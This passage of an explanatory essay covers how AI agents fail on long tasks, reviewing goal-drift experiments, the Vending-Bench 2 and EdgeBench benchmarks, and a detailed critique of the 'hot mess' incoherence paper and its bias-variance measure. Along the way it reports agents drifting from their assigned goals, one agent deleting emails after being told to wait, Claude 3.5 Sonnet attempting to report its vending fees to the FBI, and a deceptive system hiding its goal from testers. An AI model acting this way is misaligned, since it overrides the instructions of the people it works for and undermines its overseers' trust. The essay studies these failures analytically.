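Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when such breakdowns start and when an agent's context window fills up and it loses its early instructions. This fits the trading experiments, where the content of an agent's history mattered more than its length.

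Andon Labs, which made the test, released Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. Agents start with $500, run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and are scored on their bank balance at the end. When the benchmark was released, Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. These large improvements could just as easily come from choosing better suppliers as from keeping to the objective more steadily.

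### Twelve hours with feedback

In most tests, agents find out how well they did only at the end, if at all. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents at least 12 hours to work on each of 134 tasks and let them submit their work for scoring along the way. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, locating the source of groundwater pollution and proving theorems. Experts spent an estimated average of 57 hours on each task.

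The agents improved throughout their runs. Between two and 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 39.0 to 51.3 out of 100, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4. Individual runs improved much less smoothly. On a task that required reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, only 27 of a GPT-5.5 agent's 224 submissions were noticeable improvements, but its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Each time it got stuck, it used the feedback to find the weakest part of its analysis and worked on that.

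Running for longer also gives an agent more chances to be lucky. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs, on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1, so the agent gained from what it learned earlier in the run.

The same agent didn't necessarily have to pursue the objective throughout. In a method called the Ralph loop, the harness repeatedly starts a fresh agent on the same files, with notes on progress and feedback from previous attempts. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 43.4 this way and 42.6 in an ordinary continuous run. Another method has the agent write down its goal at the start and keep it active until the work passes its checks. This raised GPT-5.4's average score from 26.1 to 31.8, but GPT-5.5's only from 42.6 to 43.1. Each task was run at most three times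 and results on single tasks varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A larger context window helped too, even though the agents could save notes and files. With a million tokens instead of 200,000, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12.

*EdgeBench* is better evidence about learning than about an agent's own persistence. Even in the ordinary runs, the harness stops agents from quitting early and restarts them after a crash. The score at any time is also the best result so far, so an agent could abandon its goal after six hours without lowering its score.

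### Telling the failures apart

The simplest way to test whether an agent lacks a skill is to give it the same decision in a short task with the goal clearly stated. An agent that lacks the skill will fail again, but one that had only lost track of its goal will succeed. Arike and colleagues ran a similar test by deleting the agents' histories while leaving their portfolios unchanged. Drift no longer grew with the length of the earlier phase, so the agents evidently had the skill to return to their original goal.

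An agent that has lost track of its goal is harder to distinguish from one that has adopted another. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end which goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered correctly, even in the setting where it kept shares it should have sold. Keeping them looks more like overlooking part of the job than adopting a new goal. GPT-4o mini usually answered wrongly. Without the competing messages, agents that answered wrongly nearly always described a mixture of the two goals, but with the messages some named profit alone.

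An agent's description of its goal may be inaccurate, so its behaviour is a better guide. The table shows what three tests should reveal.

| Test | The agent lacks a skill | It has lost track of the goal | It has adopted another goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it the same decision with a short history and a clear goal | It still fails | It succeeds | It succeeds if it picked up the new goal during the long run |
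| Repeat the goal during the long run | It still fails | It recovers | It may ignore the reminder |
| Change which actions serve the suspected new goal | Its choices don't follow the change | Its choices don't follow the change | Its choices follow the change |

The last test would be especially useful in the trading simulation. If low-emission shares became the profitable ones after the profit-making phase, an agent that had adopted profit as its goal would start buying them, while an agent copying its past purchases would keep buying the old shares. The test with meaningless strings only partly separates these explanations. Copying nonsense can't serve any rival goal, so the test shows that imitation can make an agent depart from its assigned objective, but not that imitation explains every purchase of a profitable share.

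Reminding an agent of its instructions can be a misleading test of whether it forgot them, because it may obey the reminder without having forgotten anything. The test is more informative when the agent disobeys. In the email experiment described earlier, the agent sometimes deleted emails even after Wang and colleagues had repeated the instruction to wait. It may have treated an empty inbox as its new goal, or simply obeyed the latest message, which prompted it to continue. If that message had instead asked for a summary of the inbox, only an agent whose goal was to empty it would have had a reason to keep deleting.

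## Whether AI failures on long tasks are random or systematic

Having an agent repeat a task it failed can help show why it failed. An agent that has adopted the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, whereas a muddled agent's failures should vary. If muddle becomes the main cause of failure as AI improves, that would be some evidence against the idea that very capable agents settle on a fixed final objective.

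### The proposal that smarter agents are less coherent

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans. Language models that behave unexpectedly rarely seem to be pursuing another goal, and a small change in the wording of a request can change what they do. He also argued that pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

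Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with the survey of sixty entities described earlier. Fourteen researchers took part, most with a background in both neuroscience and machine learning, and four of them drew up the list of entities. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each person, and never asked anyone to rank both intelligence and coherence.

On average, the more intelligent one group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the other group judged it. This held separately for living creatures, human organisations and machine learning models. The models were also judged far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

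Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and suggested that people may understand clever entities less well. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because more of its behaviour puzzles us.

Even if the raters were right, we can infer little from the survey about what an entity can achieve. Sohl-Dickstein told the people ranking intelligence to ignore how effectively each entity uses it, and nobody ranked effectiveness separately. He acknowledged that smarter entities might be less coherent and still more effective. He treats effectiveness as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction that an entity applies coherently. An entity that applies 90% of 10 units of capability would then have an effectiveness of 9, while one that applies 30% of 1,000 units would have an effectiveness of 300.

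Critics concentrated on whether an agent must be coherent to be dangerous. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on LessWrong, one reader took the argument to assume that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. A reply said the argument was obviously wrong when put like that. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thought it more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* suggested that a civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, even if the worm is more coherent.

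These are good objections to the conclusion that incoherent AI would be less dangerous. They don't show that intelligent agents have a fixed final objective, and most of the critics didn't claim that.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in statistical terms, as a prediction about the bias and variance of an AI's behaviour. In 2026 he and four colleagues turned this into a measurement. Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same task at least 30 times and compared its answers with the right one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer, and variance is how widely the separate answers scatter around their average. The two add up to the total error:

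error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 1 as more of the error comes from variance.

Suppose two models repeatedly take a ten-question exam with four options per question, and both average seven right answers. Model A gets the same seven questions right every time and picks the same wrong options on the other three. Model B has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and a 10% chance of picking each wrong option.

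Hägele and colleagues use several versions of the formula. The Brier score is the easiest to work out by hand. It records an answer as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, then adds up the squared differences from the correct answer, recorded the same way. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, so a model that is wrong 30% of the time has an average error of 0.6.

| | Accuracy | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
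|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 70% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Model B's average answer puts 0.7 on the right option and 0.1 on each of the others, so its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.12. The remaining 0.48 of its error is variance.

If we ask Model B each question four times and average its answers, the variance drops to a quarter and the error falls from 0.60 to 0.24, while doing the same with Model A changes nothing. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect of averaging with OpenAI's o4-mini, using up to 32 answers at a time. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first before making another.

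On programming tasks, an agent is scored by which automatic tests its code passes. If it passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. Over a large set of tests, error-incoherence is therefore roughly the share of failures that would become passes if the agent redid the job from scratch.

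### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, all from 2025. The tasks included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. The models also answered safety questions, such as how they would feel about being disconnected. The agents attempted each of 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified 30 times.

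The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and the programming tasks by how many actions the model took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model, but by different amounts. In programming, o3-mini's errors were the most consistent at first but lost consistency fastest as its runs got longer, while o4-mini's started less consistent and changed less. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt.

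A commenter called this result trivial because any agent makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but the share of mistakes that are random doesn't have to grow with the total. If an agent's chance of passing every test falls from 60% to 20%, its error-incoherence falls from 0.6 to 0.2, because it fails more consistently. In the programming experiments, agents made more errors on longer tasks, and a larger share of those errors came from variance, which task difficulty alone doesn't explain.

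Harder questions could still cause both longer reasoning and less consistent answers. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was considerably higher in the longer attempts. Programming runs with more actions than usual showed the same pattern.

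*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this comparison is inconclusive. On many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can plausibly support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question itself, whichever model was answering.

A better test is to change the length of the reasoning directly. Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA by raising the reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So long reasoning in itself probably doesn't make answers random. A model may reason for longer because it is already uncertain between several answers. The budget test isn't perfect either, since extra time may also help a model catch its mistakes.

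The longest of these tasks were also fairly short. Each programming run stopped after 250 messages or an hour, while some of the tests in the last section ran for 12 hours.

### Larger models and mixed results

The results for model size are much less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on the hard ones.

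A larger model can therefore have less variance than a smaller one and still score as more incoherent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.30, and a large one has 0.08 and 0.16. The large model has about half the variance and less than half the total error, but its error-incoherence is 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the small one.

Hägele and colleagues repeated the test with two other model families, Gemma3 and Llama3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size for Gemma3 but not for Llama3. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence fell with size for Gemma3 on four of the five question groups, and dismisses the increases for Qwen3 as noise.

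One of the paper's authors replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those two is the 2023 survey, which recorded people's impressions and didn't measure errors. The other is an experiment with small networks that the researchers trained themselves.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

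That experiment was meant to show whether a network learns to aim at the right target before it learns to reach it reliably. The target was the single lowest point of a mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow valley. A simple program walked downhill from a random starting place, taking steps of a fixed length. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of these walks in a four-dimensional version of the valley and set a tenth aside for checking. They trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers to predict the program's next step from its current position.

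Each network then made walks of 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks followed the original program for longer and finished closer to the bottom. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

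This variance means something different from the variance in the language model experiments, because it comes from comparing walks with different starting points. The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so a network would repeat exactly the same walk from the same starting point. If it always got stuck in one place from one starting point and in another place from a second, its failures would be completely predictable, but this method would count the distance between the two places as variance.

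The experiment is still relevant to Flint's idea of an optimising system, which should reach its target from many starting points. It is weaker evidence about whether AI will adopt wrong goals, because every walk in the training data led to the same place and the networks had no other goal to learn. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that the small networks had high bias because they lacked ability, not because they were pursuing a different target. Some also got stuck early, which reduced their variance and made them look more coherent.

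Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost no possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. Claude Opus 4.5, in a passage it wrote for the critique, replies that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. One of the paper's authors accepted this and said it was the point, since nearly every useful property takes hard work to instil. But if so, the rarity of optimisers is no special reason to expect incoherence, which depends on how strongly training pushes models towards optimising.

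The same author argued that AI companies push to reduce total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. This seems right for a task with a known correct answer. If training removed all error, a model would aim at the correct target and reach it every time, so the question is whether the error remaining before that point is mostly bias or variance.

### What a high or low score can hide

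Error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, but not how many. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Over 99.9% of its error is variance, so it scores as almost completely incoherent, although it rarely errs.

This problem is serious because it affects the capable models that the theory is about. An agent that passes each test 60% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.60. If it improves to 99%, its score rises to 0.99, even though it is far more reliable and its errors were random from the start. Whenever a model's mistakes are mostly random slips, making fewer of them raises the score.

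One author replied that such a model would be in a much better position than one with a consistent bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one attempt to the next. That is a fair defence of measuring the type of error, but it doesn't justify calling a nearly perfect model incoherent.

The broken model mentioned earlier, which gives every question the same answer, has the opposite score, and the author agreed that it counts as perfectly coherent. Another commenter thought this hardly mattered, since the study is about what happens as models become very capable. But the example also shows that bias needn't come from a wrong goal. If a model assigns 25% to each of four options on every question, its error is entirely bias, even though those probabilities only express uncertainty.

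Randomness can also be the best policy. A good player of rock-paper-scissors chooses moves at random so that her opponent can't predict them, and a novelist may want a model that suggests something different each time. The study's tasks have definite targets, so these cases don't affect its results, but they make the measure hard to extend to games or creative work.

Another objection in the critique is that the paper ignores AI systems that hide their real goals. One author answered that a deceptive system's errors would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true once the system acts on its goal, but until then it does what its testers want. The only errors they see are ordinary slips, so it scores as highly incoherent.

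The best argument for the study's relevance came from a commenter, who reasoned that a very capable agent with the wrong goal would know how to reach that goal, so it should usually fail in the same way. If capable models instead fail in many different ways, the commenter argued, this is some evidence that they aren't pursuing a wrong goal. The commenter still called the study extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

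### The reply and the revised paper

One author accepted that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. The same author listed two other kinds of coherence that the study hadn't examined: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single run are related. They also admitted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for the safety of advanced AI. Another author defended the paper but apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily.

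The team then revised both. The table compares the earlier wording with what Hägele and colleagues write now.

| Where | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the measure | Incoherence | Error-incoherence |
| Abstract, on long reasoning | The models become more incoherent | Their failures become more incoherent |
| Blog post, on model size | Larger models needn't be supercoherent | Larger models' errors needn't be more coherent |
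| Blog post, on future AI | The results are evidence that failures may look like industrial accidents | The results are "a piece of evidence" for this |

The new name is an improvement. Hägele and colleagues' experiments compared the results of separate attempts, but a reader of their conference abstract could easily think that a model loses its train of thought as it reasons. The blog post now also explains that the method needs tasks with well-defined targets, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals.

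The revision changed the paper's vocabulary more than its conclusions. The abstract still predicts that future AI will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, and a heading still says that models become more incoherent the longer they reason.

### Erratic between runs but steady within one

Suppose a bakery asks an apprentice to make rye bread on 30 separate mornings. Each morning she mishears the order as a different kind of loaf, then works carefully and only on that loaf until closing time. Her errors have high variance across days, although she sticks to one objective throughout each day.

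A second apprentice hears the order correctly, but at eleven every morning he loses interest in the rye, leaves the dough and polishes the windows. His error-incoherence is zero because he fails in the same way every day, even though he never sticks with the task until it is done.

The scores in the programming experiments don't show whether an agent worked towards one mistaken idea for the whole run or changed direction ten times, because the tests examine only the finished code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempt to report its vending-machine fees to the FBI would count as variance if it happened in one run out of 30, even though the model acted on a single mistaken belief during that run.

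To find out whether an agent keeps to an objective, researchers would have to score its decisions at many points in the same run and check whether its errors all serve the same wrong goal. They could then change, partway through a run, which actions serve that goal, as in the test suggested for the trading simulation.
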